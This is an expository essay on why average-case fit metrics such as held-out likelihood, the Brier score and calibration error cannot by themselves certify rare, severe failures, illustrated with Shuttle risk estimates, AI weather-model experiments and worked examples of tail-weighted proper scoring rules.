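# Whether average-case fit metrics can certify the tail behaviour that matters for AI safety

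## What the question is and the terms it needs

An average-case fit metric measures how closely a model's predictions match data, averaged over many test cases. Held-out likelihood, calibration error and ranking accuracy are examples, and developers routinely accept models because they score well on such metrics. But much of AI safety concerns failures that are rare or that do most of their damage in extreme cases. The question is whether a good average score supports any firm claim about those failures.

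In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. Suppose someone had scored both forecasts on each flight with the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The score is measured in nats, and lower is better. A safe flight gives the engineers a score of 0.01005 nats and the managers 0.00001. After the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident, the managers' average would have been better by about a hundredth of a nat. The 25th flight, in which Challenger was lost, would have given the engineers a score of 4.6 nats and the managers 11.5, leaving the engineers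 with the better average.

A later NASA analysis, reported by the space-news site collectSPACE, estimated the risk on those flights at about 1 in 10. If that is right, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of ten and the managers by a factor of ten thousand, and the run of 24 safe flights had only about a 7 per cent chance of happening.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a similar situation with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on the full record from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they deleted every sample with very low air pressure in the tropics, which removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a control, they deleted the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. All three versions had similar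 average error on global and tropical weather in 2018–2023, but their forecasts differed on the 20 Category 5 storms of those years. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the version trained without strong tropical storms showed Lee weakening at first, with its pressure above 980 hectopascals for five days. Nearly all forecasts from the other two versions went below 970, the Category 5 threshold. Nothing in the bad forecasts indicated the error, because they looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate storm.

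### Scores, regret and calibration

A scoring rule S(P, y) assigns a penalty to a forecast distribution P when the outcome y occurs. The sign is a convention. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses penalties, while older work often uses rewards.

The log score is

S(P, y) = −ln p(y),

where p(y) is the probability, or probability density, that P gives to y. Its mean over data not used in training is the held-out likelihood. Perplexity, the usual figure for language models, is the exponential of the mean log score per token (a word or piece of a word).

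The Brier score applies to events that either happen (y = 1) or do not (y = 0):

S(p, y) = (p − y)².

Shuttle engineers' and managers' estimates of the probability of failure differed by a factor of a thousand. Yet over the 25 flights up to and including the Challenger disaster, their average Brier scores would have been almost the same, at 0.0393 for the engineers and 0.0400 for the managers.

For quantities such as wind speed, meteorologists favour the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

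CRPS(P, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the probability that P gives to values up to x, and 1{y ≤ x} equals one if the outcome was at most x and zero otherwise. Suppose the wind at a harbour will be 20 metres per second with probability 99 per cent and 70 with probability 1 per cent. A forecaster who states exactly that has an expected CRPS of 0.495. One who leaves the hurricane out and forecasts 20 for certain has 0.500. Under the log score the same omission brings an infinite penalty on the day the hurricane comes.

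All three rules are strictly proper. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty of forecast P when outcomes follow the true distribution Q. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only P = Q gives equality. The absolute error |p − y| is not proper. If a disaster has a true chance of 1 per cent, a forecast of zero minimises the expected absolute error, so the rule rewards forecasters for calling the disaster impossible.

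Regret is the gap between a forecast's expected penalty and that of the truth, S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q). For the log score it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

If the true risk of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100, the managers' regret would be 0.059 nats per flight under the log score and about 0.0001 under the Brier score. A held-out score estimates S(P, Q), which is regret plus the unpredictability of the world. Nobody knows how much each contributes, so no test measures regret directly. Comparing two models on the same data cancels the unpredictability and leaves only the difference in their regrets.

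Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual way to measure it is to sort n forecasts into bins by stated probability and compute

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) · |f_b − p_b|,

where bin b holds n_b forecasts with mean stated probability p_b and observed frequency f_b. Suppose a model gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm to a group of requests that makes up 1 per cent of the test set, and harm follows 10 per cent of them. With perfect calibration everywhere else, the calibration error is about 0.001, which looks excellent. A forecast can also have good calibration and little use. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that forecasts drawn from the long-run climate record are calibrated by construction but often too vague to help.

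### What "the tail" refers to

The tail is the set of outcomes above some high threshold of severity or score, which are rare under the test distribution. But people use the word for several different concerns, and a fix for one may not help with another.

"Tail" sometimes means cases that are rare in the test data, whatever their consequences. The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of a self-driving car with 100 subsystems. If a fault can arise from any six of them interacting, there are about a trillion places for faults to occur. Each fault is rare and unlike the others, so patching one does not fix the rest.

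Severity is a separate matter. If the probability density of a loss of size x falls off as x to the power −1.5, every loss is finite but the expected loss is infinite. An insurer facing such losses could prevent 95 per cent of its fires and still have an infinite expected loss, because the few largest fires are what make it infinite. A commenter on the essay rightly objected that real insurers cannot lose more than the total value of what they insure, which makes the mean finite. Even so, it remains unclear how much of the mean comes from losses that no test has yet recorded.

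The tail can also mean a region that a person or a system seeks out. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that users may search for inputs that trigger catastrophic behaviour, with more resources than the developer spent on the same search. A planner that picks the action with the best predicted result does something similar even when nobody intends harm, because it favours actions whose results are overestimated. How often such a region appeared in the test data is then a poor guide to how often it appears in use.

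### What it takes to certify

To certify is to support a stated upper bound on a failure probability or an expected harm, with explicit confidence and assumptions. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI engineering assistant M receives project descriptions drawn from a distribution D, and a detector C flags catastrophic suggestions. The quantity to bound is the probability that C flags M's output. A certificate might put this probability below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, assuming that real requests follow D and that C misses no catastrophic suggestions.

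A ranking is the much weaker claim that model A had a lower mean penalty than model B on the same cases. Even that depends on the choice of rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Evidence can also suggest that a model is safe, that is, make its safety more likely, without quantifying the remaining risk.

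Safety engineers work with targets for the probability of dangerous failure, but most AI safety tests do not use them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

### Reward models, world models and risk predictors

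A reward model scores outputs in place of human judgement, and developers use it to train another model or to select among that model's answers. They usually evaluate the reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs of answers in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions, so a planner can test actions before taking them. Its developers usually report mean prediction error or held-out likelihood on recorded experience. FourCastNet is similar but takes no actions as input.

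A risk predictor outputs the probability or frequency of a harmful event, as the Shuttle engineers and managers did by judgement. The common metrics are the Brier score, the log score and calibration error. Some recent methods estimate how often a language model will produce a particular rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that these methods need their own score, because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude and because underestimates can hide real failures while overestimates waste auditors' time.

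### The argument to be tested

The mean score is the sum of the model's penalties on all cases, each weighted by how often the case appears in the test data. Expected harm is the sum of the chances of failure on all cases, each weighted by how often the case occurs in use and how severe the failure would be. The difficulty comes from the difference between these weights.

1. A mean score weights cases by their frequency in the test data. In copying experiments in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a model continued one kind of sequence correctly with high probability at most lengths, while its chance of continuing another kind correctly collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two nevertheless drew closer together as the sequences grew. The same weighting affects what a model learns. The Alignment Research Center observes that a feature which tracks lethality might matter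 a great deal for predicting catastrophe and be almost useless for reducing KL divergence on typical inputs.

2. Harm is weighted by severity and by frequency in use, and optimisation changes the frequency in use. So does scale: a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations appears ten times a day in a service with a million conversations daily. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant requests are in practice, and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

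3. Near-equal scores can therefore go with very different expected harm, and better scores can go with worse behaviour at the extreme. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020 the AI models had lower average error for wind, and all but one did for temperature. On record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the record fell.

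4. A finite test set need not reveal the difference. *SCARCE* (2026) puts the cost of estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10 per cent, by plain sampling, at about ten million runs. A test of 10,000 cases would contain no such failure nine times out of ten.

A good average therefore does not by itself certify the tail. A developer may add assumptions, for instance that errors on rare cases shrink along with errors on common ones, but the question is then whether those assumptions hold.

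### The case for averages

There are decent reasons to think that good average fit often goes with good tail behaviour. The two sums allow two models to differ only in a small region where outcomes are terrible, but training seldom produces such pairs. A strictly proper score is best only when the whole distribution is right, including the tail, so a model that keeps improving must eventually get the tail right. However, a forecast with the wrong tail can come arbitrarily close to the best score. Whatever helps a model predict common cases, such as a grasp of the physics, may also help it predict rare ones. In the discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one commenter argued that an AI system capable enough to cause an existential catastrophe would have to generalise very well, and would therefore cope with the long tail too. The reply was that competence might generalise while the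 system's motivation did not.

Weather forecasting also provides evidence that better average fit can carry over to extremes, though much more for storm position than for peak wind. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI models that produce many possible futures instead of one. On 41 storms from 2025, a model called FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of storm position than the leading physics-based ensemble about 90 per cent of the time. Both AI models in that comparison improved on the physics-based ensemble's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) by more around cyclones than over the whole globe, the opposite of what a sceptic would predict. But they still underestimated peak winds, and the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. In the same study's tests on 2021–2023 storms, GenCast had the better CRPS near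 cyclones but the larger error in peak wind at short and intermediate lead times.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports a stronger result for a model called WeatherNext Cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its track and intensity forecasts were ahead of those from leading operational models by a day or more of lead time on average. But its developers trained it on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data, so at least part of the gain comes from training that targeted the tail.

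The FourCastNet experiment also gives the optimists some support. Sun and colleagues trained other versions on data that lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The version trained without any strong tropical storms got no such help from strong storms outside the tropics, which work by different physics. Every version had about the same global accuracy. Success depended on whether the training data included storms of the right kind, and the researchers knew which versions had such data because they had built the datasets, not because the score showed it.

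## How little a rare event moves a held-out score

The effect of a rare event on an average score is easiest to calculate when the event either happens or does not. Let q be its true probability and p the probability that a model gives it. The regret under the log score, in nats per case, is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1 in a million and the model gives it 1 in a billion. The first term is 0.000001 × ln 1000, or about 0.0000069. The second is about −0.0000010. It is negative because the model scores slightly better than an accurate forecaster when no disaster happens. The regret is the sum, about 0.0000059 nats per case.

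When both probabilities are small, the formula is close to q(ln r − 1 + 1/r), where r = q/p is the factor by which the model underestimates the risk. For a given r, the result is proportional to the true probability q, and it depends on r mainly through its logarithm. A model that gave the disaster a probability of 1 in a trillion, a further thousandfold error, would add only another 0.0000069 nats.

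### The gaps that rank models

In spring 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest in which entrants trained very small language models and competed on held-out loss. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 2,000 submissions from more than 1,000 people. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats per byte of text, according to the contest documentation on Mintlify. That margin is about 850 times the regret from the thousandfold error in the disaster's probability.

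The gaps between leading models are larger than the disaster's regret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the held-out loss of the company's base models and proposed using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. The figures are log-perplexities, which are mean log scores per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is some 13,500 times the disaster's regret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February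 2026. At that pace, OpenAI's models improve by the disaster's regret, 0.0000059 nats, every 20 minutes.

Even this comparison overstates how much the error changes the score, because it assumes the disaster could happen at every token. If it could happen at only one token in each 1,000-token conversation, the same error would add 0.000000006 nats to the mean loss per token.

Under the Brier score the regret is (q − p)², which here is about 0.000000000001. For a given factor of error, making the event ten times rarer cuts the regret to a tenth under the log score and to a hundredth under the Brier score. Ruling the event out can also get a better expected Brier score than overestimating its probability. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, an event has a probability of 1 in 10, and a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 4. However rare the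 event is, zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the disaster has a chance of 1 in a million, calling it impossible gets a better expected score than giving it a chance of 3 in a million.

This is one reason some forecasters of extreme events favour the log score. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) recommends it for rare events because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 to explain that the log score depends on relative differences between forecasts, while the Brier score depends on absolute differences. The paper says the Brier score may therefore suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

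Despite this advantage, the log score doesn't penalise underestimating a rare risk more than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true risk is 1 in a million, a forecast of 1 in 100,000 has a regret of 0.0000067 nats, against 0.0000059 for a forecast of 1 in a billion. A tenfold overestimate therefore scores worse on average than a thousandfold underestimate. The general pattern follows from a result in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which describes a family of scores with a parameter α. Squared error has α = 0, and the log score behaves like α = 1 for small probabilities. Underestimates are penalised more than overestimates by the same factor only when α is above 1.5.

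### What a small regret guarantees

A small regret does limit the error on every event, however rare. Let A be any set of outcomes, such as all those that count as disasters, with true probability q(A) and model probability p(A). Splitting the sum that defines the KL divergence into outcomes inside and outside A gives

KL(Q‖P) = kl(q(A), p(A)) + q(A) · KL_A + (1 − q(A)) · KL_rest.

Here kl is the two-outcome formula from the start of the section, and KL_A and KL_rest are the divergences between truth and model within the two groups. Neither divergence can be negative, because the log score is proper. So the regret on whether a disaster happened cannot exceed the regret on the full outcome. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which discarding detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

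Now take a model within 0.001 nats of the truth that gives a disaster 1 in a million. The highest true rate compatible with both facts is the solution of

q ln(q/0.000001) − q + 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

which is q ≈ 0.000226, or about 1 in 4,400. The disaster could be 226 times as likely as the model's figure. No cleverer argument from the same two facts can lower that ceiling, because a model that is exactly right about everything except how often disasters happen would reach it.

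For other levels of regret, and the same forecast of 1 in a million, the ceilings are as follows.

| Regret (nats per case) | Highest compatible true rate | Largest absolute error under Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 640 | 7.1 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 1 in 4,400 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 27,000 | 0.71 percentage points |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 122,000 | 0.22 percentage points |
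| 0.000001 | 1 in 368,000 | 0.07 percentage points |

The regret has to be as low as the forecast probability to guarantee that the true rate is at most e (about 2.7) times the forecast. When the regret is much larger than that, the forecast hardly affects the ceiling on the true rate. For example, at a regret of 0.001 nats, cutting the forecast probability of a disaster from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion lowers the ceiling only to about 1 in 10,500.

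Pinsker's inequality is the textbook way of turning a KL divergence into a statement about probabilities, and for rare events it is much weaker. For two outcomes it states that

kl(q, p) ≥ 2(q − p)².

To see why, we can fix q and subtract the right side from the left. The slope of the difference with respect to p is (p − q) · [1/(p(1 − p)) − 4]. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, the bracket is never negative, so the difference is smallest at p = q, where it is zero. A regret of 0.001 nats therefore limits the absolute error to √0.0005, or about 0.022. That is a useful guarantee for a coin toss, but for a disaster that the model puts at 1 in a million, it allows a true rate of 1 in 45. The bound is this loose because it uses 4 in place of 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4 at p = ½ but is about a million at p = 1 in a million.

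Developers usually report a language model's loss per token, but regret adds up over a text. A regret of 0.001 nats per token comes to 1 nat over an answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in a million to some feature of the whole answer, a regret of 1 nat allows that feature's true frequency to be as high as 9.5 per cent.

A language model that generates text, rather than forecasting events, may also do something that almost never occurs in its data. If an outcome never occurs in the data and the model produces it with probability p, the regret is −ln(1 − p). A model with a regret of 0.001 nats per case could therefore produce such an outcome about once in every thousand cases.

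Other measures of distance are more sensitive. The chi-squared divergence, Σ (q(y) − p(y))²/p(y), divides by the model's own small probability. In the original example, where the model gives 1 in a billion to an event whose true probability is 1 in a million, it is about 0.001, some 170 times the KL divergence. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, explains that KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, which damps rare and very large ratios, while those ratios dominate the chi-squared divergence. This also makes the chi-squared divergence hard to estimate from data, because a sample without the rare cases misses most of it.

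### Why the regret is seldom known

All these guarantees start from a known regret, but a held-out score combines regret with the unpredictability of the data. For the log score the sum is

expected held-out loss = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P),

where H(Q), the entropy, is the part that no model can remove. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) calls it a fixed positive offset. For training this is harmless. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that minimising the loss and minimising the KL divergence come to the same thing. It does matter for certification, which depends on how large the remaining divergence is.

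OpenAI's model has a loss of 0.76 nats per token, but its regret depends on the entropy of the test data. If the entropy were 0.759, the regret would be 0.001, and an event that the model gave a probability of 1 in a million at each token could really happen as often as once in 4,400 tokens. If the entropy were 0.70, the regret would be 0.06, and the event could happen as often as about once in 130 tokens. If we knew only that the entropy cannot be negative, the regret could be the whole 0.76, and the event could happen at up to about 7 per cent of tokens.

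It is also hard to infer the floor from the point where progress slows. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. An observer in late 2025 might reasonably have put the floor near 0.9. Later models went below 0.8, so that guess would have been wrong by at least 0.14 nats, more than 20,000 times the regret from the disaster. Part of the plateau may reflect a change in tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small, but neither problem makes the floor easier to find.

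Outside estimates of the entropy of English are rough too. The Parameter Golf documentation puts it at about 1.0 bit per byte, compared with 1.2244 for the contest's baseline model. *Parameter Golf* (2026) converts bits per byte to nats per token by multiplying by ln 2 and by the number of bytes per token, about 2.4 for the baseline's vocabulary. If the true entropy were 0.9 instead of 1.0, the baseline's regret would be larger by about 0.17 nats per token. An error of that size in the assumed entropy could hide the regret from many misjudged disasters.

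There is even some doubt about which floor is relevant. The output of a pseudorandom number generator is fully determined by its program and starting value, yet no practical observer can predict it. Wilson (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separates this unpredictability, called "time-bounded entropy", from the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn. A model might have a large regret against the true process that no feasible training would remove, or a small, avoidable regret concentrated on the cases that matter, and the loss does not show which.

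Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the challenges to his own proposal, along with the difficulty of comparing laboratories. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not very concerned about the floor. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to slow the development of more capable models, because a limit on loss only requires agreement on a number. But bounding the probability of disaster requires knowing how far the model's loss is above the floor.

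The distance must also be for the right system. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later training shapes how the released assistant behaves, so even if someone found the base model's exact regret, the bounds above would apply to the base model and not to the released assistant.

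### The unbounded penalty

A defender of the log score can reply that its penalty has no upper limit. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns anyone judged by the log score against rounding an event's probability down to zero, because their loss will be infinite if the event happens. Forecasters who know this have a strong reason to estimate tail probabilities carefully.

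The penalty arrives only if the event is in the held-out set. The chance that n independent cases include at least one event of probability q is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For an event of 1 in a million, that chance reaches 95 per cent at about 3 million cases. For events at the level of single tokens this is not many. It is a great many if a case is a rocket flight or a long task carried out by an AI agent, and near-duplicates do not count as independent. Until the event turns up, the overconfident model has the better score, by about 0.000001 nats per case. (An empty test does put a ceiling on the event's rate, but that comes from counting cases and owes nothing to the log score.)

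When the event does turn up, the penalty is smaller than the word "unbounded" suggests. The model that gave it a probability of 1 in a billion scores 20.7 nats on that case, while an accurate forecaster, who gave it 1 in a million, scores 13.8. The difference of 6.9 nats is averaged over the whole test set. A set of 100,000 cases has about a 10 per cent chance of containing the event, and one occurrence would add only 0.00007 nats to the mean. For one occurrence to move the mean by the 0.005 nats that Parameter Golf required, the set could have no more than about 1,400 cases, and a set that small has about a 1 in 700 chance of containing the event. A test set large enough to be likely to contain the event is therefore too large for the event to show in the average. Someone who read through the worst individual scores might notice it, but that is a separate check from the average score.

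A forecast of exactly zero is different, because a single occurrence makes the average loss infinite at any sample size. The defender is right about this in principle, but in practice researchers often remove the infinity. *SEEDS* (2023), a study of machine-learned weather ensembles, adds 0.0000001 inside the logarithms on the grounds that no forecast is impossible. A forecast of zero then scores as if it were 1 in 10 million, and its regret for an event of 1 in a million is only 0.0000014 nats. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (2023) describes a similar practice among economists, whose theories often give some actions zero probability. They adjust the predictions to keep losses finite, since otherwise every theory that rules out an observed action would have the same infinite loss. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the penalty for forecasting zero depend on a constant that the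 researcher chose.

The infinite penalty also does not depend on what the event is. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model built never to use the letter "Z". Its perplexity would be infinite, although the omission would do little harm. But a model that gave every disaster one thousandth of its true probability could still have an excellent score.

### From probability to expected harm

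The log score does not account for severity, so the error in expected harm can be as large as the stakes allow. For example, a chemical company might use a model to decide whether each batch is safe to run. An explosion would cost $1 billion, and its true probability is 1 in a million per batch, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in a billion. The expected loss is therefore $1,000 per batch, while the model's estimate is $1. If a batch earns $100 before accidents, the company expects to gain $99 per batch but loses $900 on average. The model's regret is still only 0.0000059 nats per batch.

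A developer is unlikely to achieve an average fit good enough to rule this out. Even if the company knew that its model was within 0.001 nats of the truth, with a forecast explosion probability of 1 in a million, the sharp bound would allow an expected loss of $226,000 per batch, and Pinsker's inequality would allow about $22 million. Neither figure would help anyone decide whether to run the plant, and both depend on knowing that no explosion can cost more than $1 billion.

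The score is also least sensitive to errors about the most severe events. Compare the explosion with a leak that costs $1 million and happens once in 1,000 batches. Both have an expected cost of $1,000 per batch. If the model underestimates the leak's probability by a factor of 1,000, the regret is 0.0059 nats, enough to lose a place in a contest like Parameter Golf. The same error about the explosion produces a thousandth as much regret. For a given expected harm and factor of error, regret is inversely proportional to severity, so a developer who works to improve the average score will tend to fix the leak first.

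Researchers who estimate rare probabilities directly have begun to use measures that avoid this problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) measures error in orders of magnitude, so a tenfold underestimate is an error of 1 however rare the event is. Estimates of 0.1 and 1.9 times the true probability are equally far from it in absolute terms, but their errors on this scale are 1 and about 0.28. The model of the explosion would have an error of 3. When the severity is fixed, this is also the error in expected harm, which makes it a much better guide than regret. But calculating it requires the true probability or a trustworthy estimate of it, and the company was trying to find that probability for a disaster in deployment.

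## Scoring rules that put weight on the tail

Common cases dominate an average score, so the obvious remedy is to leave them out. A developer could score each model only on the floods, crashes or catastrophic outputs and keep the best one. The public often judges forecasters this way. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

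If people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They demonstrated it by simulating outcomes, each the sum of a normally distributed signal with variance 1/3 and normally distributed noise with variance 2/3. A "perfect" forecaster knew the signal and gave the correct distribution around it. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast.

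| Forecaster | Mean log score, all outcomes | Mean log score, top 5 per cent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but scored best on the extreme outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) produced the same reversal. The reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the signal was strong, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme outcomes too, but rare disasters tend to be hard to predict.

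The same thing happened with real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model that let volatility change over time beat a simpler one, but the simpler model did better over roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth. For inflation, scoring only the high-inflation quarters made all four models tested look worse at forecasting the current quarter than a year ahead.

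To see what goes wrong, note that selecting the extreme cases ranks forecasters exactly as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) would, where w(y) is 1 for outcomes at or above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. If the true density is g, the expected weighted log score of a forecast f is

−∫ w(y) g(y) ln f(y) dy.

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected log score in a world where outcomes follow the density w·g, rescaled to add up to one. The log score is proper, so the best forecast is the true density of that world:

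f*(y) = w(y) g(y) / ∫ w(z) g(z) dz.

The forecast with the best expected score is therefore proportional to the weight times the true distribution, so the weighted score is improper. Lerch and colleagues credit Gneiting and Ranjan with the general result, which holds for any proper score and any weight that is not constant.

Suppose that on any day a river is low with probability 0.5, normal with probability 0.4, in minor flood with probability 0.09 and in major flood with probability 0.01. A forecaster who states exactly these probabilities has a mean log score of 2.63 on flood days (lower is better). A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of a minor flood and a 10 per cent chance of a major one every day scores 0.33 on those same days.

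Selecting cases by forecast rather than by outcome does not cause this problem. A developer can safely take all the cases to which a model assigned a high risk and check how often harm followed. But this check leaves out disasters to which the model assigned a low risk.

### Scores that stay proper

A tail-weighted scoring rule is a proper scoring rule that gives extra weight to a chosen region of outcomes. Unlike with the selection above, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Three such rules are in common use. In their formulas, f is the forecast density, F(z) is the forecast probability of a value up to z, w(z) is the weight on outcome z, and W = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz. With a threshold weight, which is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it, W is the forecast probability of reaching the threshold.

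The conditional likelihood score is

CL(F, y) = −w(y) ln(f(y)/W).

A conditional tail score is zero unless the outcome reaches a chosen threshold. When it does, the score compares the outcome with the sizes that the forecast expected among extreme outcomes. This rewards a forecaster for knowing how severe extreme outcomes are, but not for knowing how often they occur. Holzmann and Klar (2016) point out in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that the score is insensitive to the forecast probability of reaching the threshold, even though that probability appears in the formula.

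The censored likelihood score is

CSL(F, y) = −w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − W).

For an extreme outcome, the censored score is the ordinary log score. For any other outcome, it depends only on the total probability that the forecast assigned to values below the threshold. The name comes from censoring in statistics, where an observer knows that a value lies below some limit but not what it is. The censored score equals the conditional score plus a log score for whether the outcome reached the threshold, so it rewards accuracy about both how often extreme outcomes occur and how large they are.

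The threshold-weighted CRPS is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier scores for forecasts that the outcome will be at most z, across every level z. The weighted version counts only the levels above the threshold. It rewards accurate probabilities at each of those levels and gives credit for near misses, so if a river rises to 6 metres, a forecast of 5 metres scores better than a forecast of 4.

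Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, showed that this rule is equivalent to replacing every forecast or observed value below the threshold with the threshold itself, then calculating the ordinary CRPS. Suppose three runs of a weather model give wind speeds of 10, 20 and 35 metres per second, the threshold is 30, and the wind turns out to be 40. The forecasts become 30, 30 and 35, and their average distance from 40 is 8.33. Half the average distance between pairs of these forecasts, counting each forecast's zero distance from itself, is 1.11. Subtracting this from 8.33 gives a score of 7.22. The score would be the same if the first two forecasts had been 5 and 25, because both are below the threshold.

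In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, these rules returned the extremist to last place. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the mean censored likelihood scores were 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist. The corresponding threshold-weighted CRPS values were 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575.

The river example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose the flood wall is 3 metres high, a minor flood reaches 4 metres and a major flood reaches 6. One forecaster confuses low and normal days but is right about floods. Another almost rules out major floods. A third gets the ratio of minor to major floods right but gives floods a tenth of their true probability. The table gives each forecaster's regret.

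| Forecast (low, normal, minor, major) | Log score | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on ordinary days (0.3, 0.6, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.093 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost no major floods (0.5, 0.4, 0.0999, 0.0001) | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.0002 |
| All floods too rare (0.55, 0.44, 0.009, 0.001) | 0.144 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.008 |

For the forecaster who almost rules out major floods, the regret under the log score is

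0.09 ln(0.09/0.0999) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) = −0.0094 + 0.0461 = 0.0367.

The censored score merges low and normal days into one outcome with probability 0.9. This forecaster has that probability right, so the regret is unchanged. For the forecaster who makes floods too rare, it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.0858 + 0.2303 = 0.1445.

The threshold-weighted CRPS is computed from cumulative probabilities. The forecast that almost rules out major floods gives a 0.9999 chance of staying at or below any level between 4 and 6 metres, when the true chance is 0.99. The regret is the square of the 0.0099 difference multiplied by the 2-metre range, or about 0.0002 metres.

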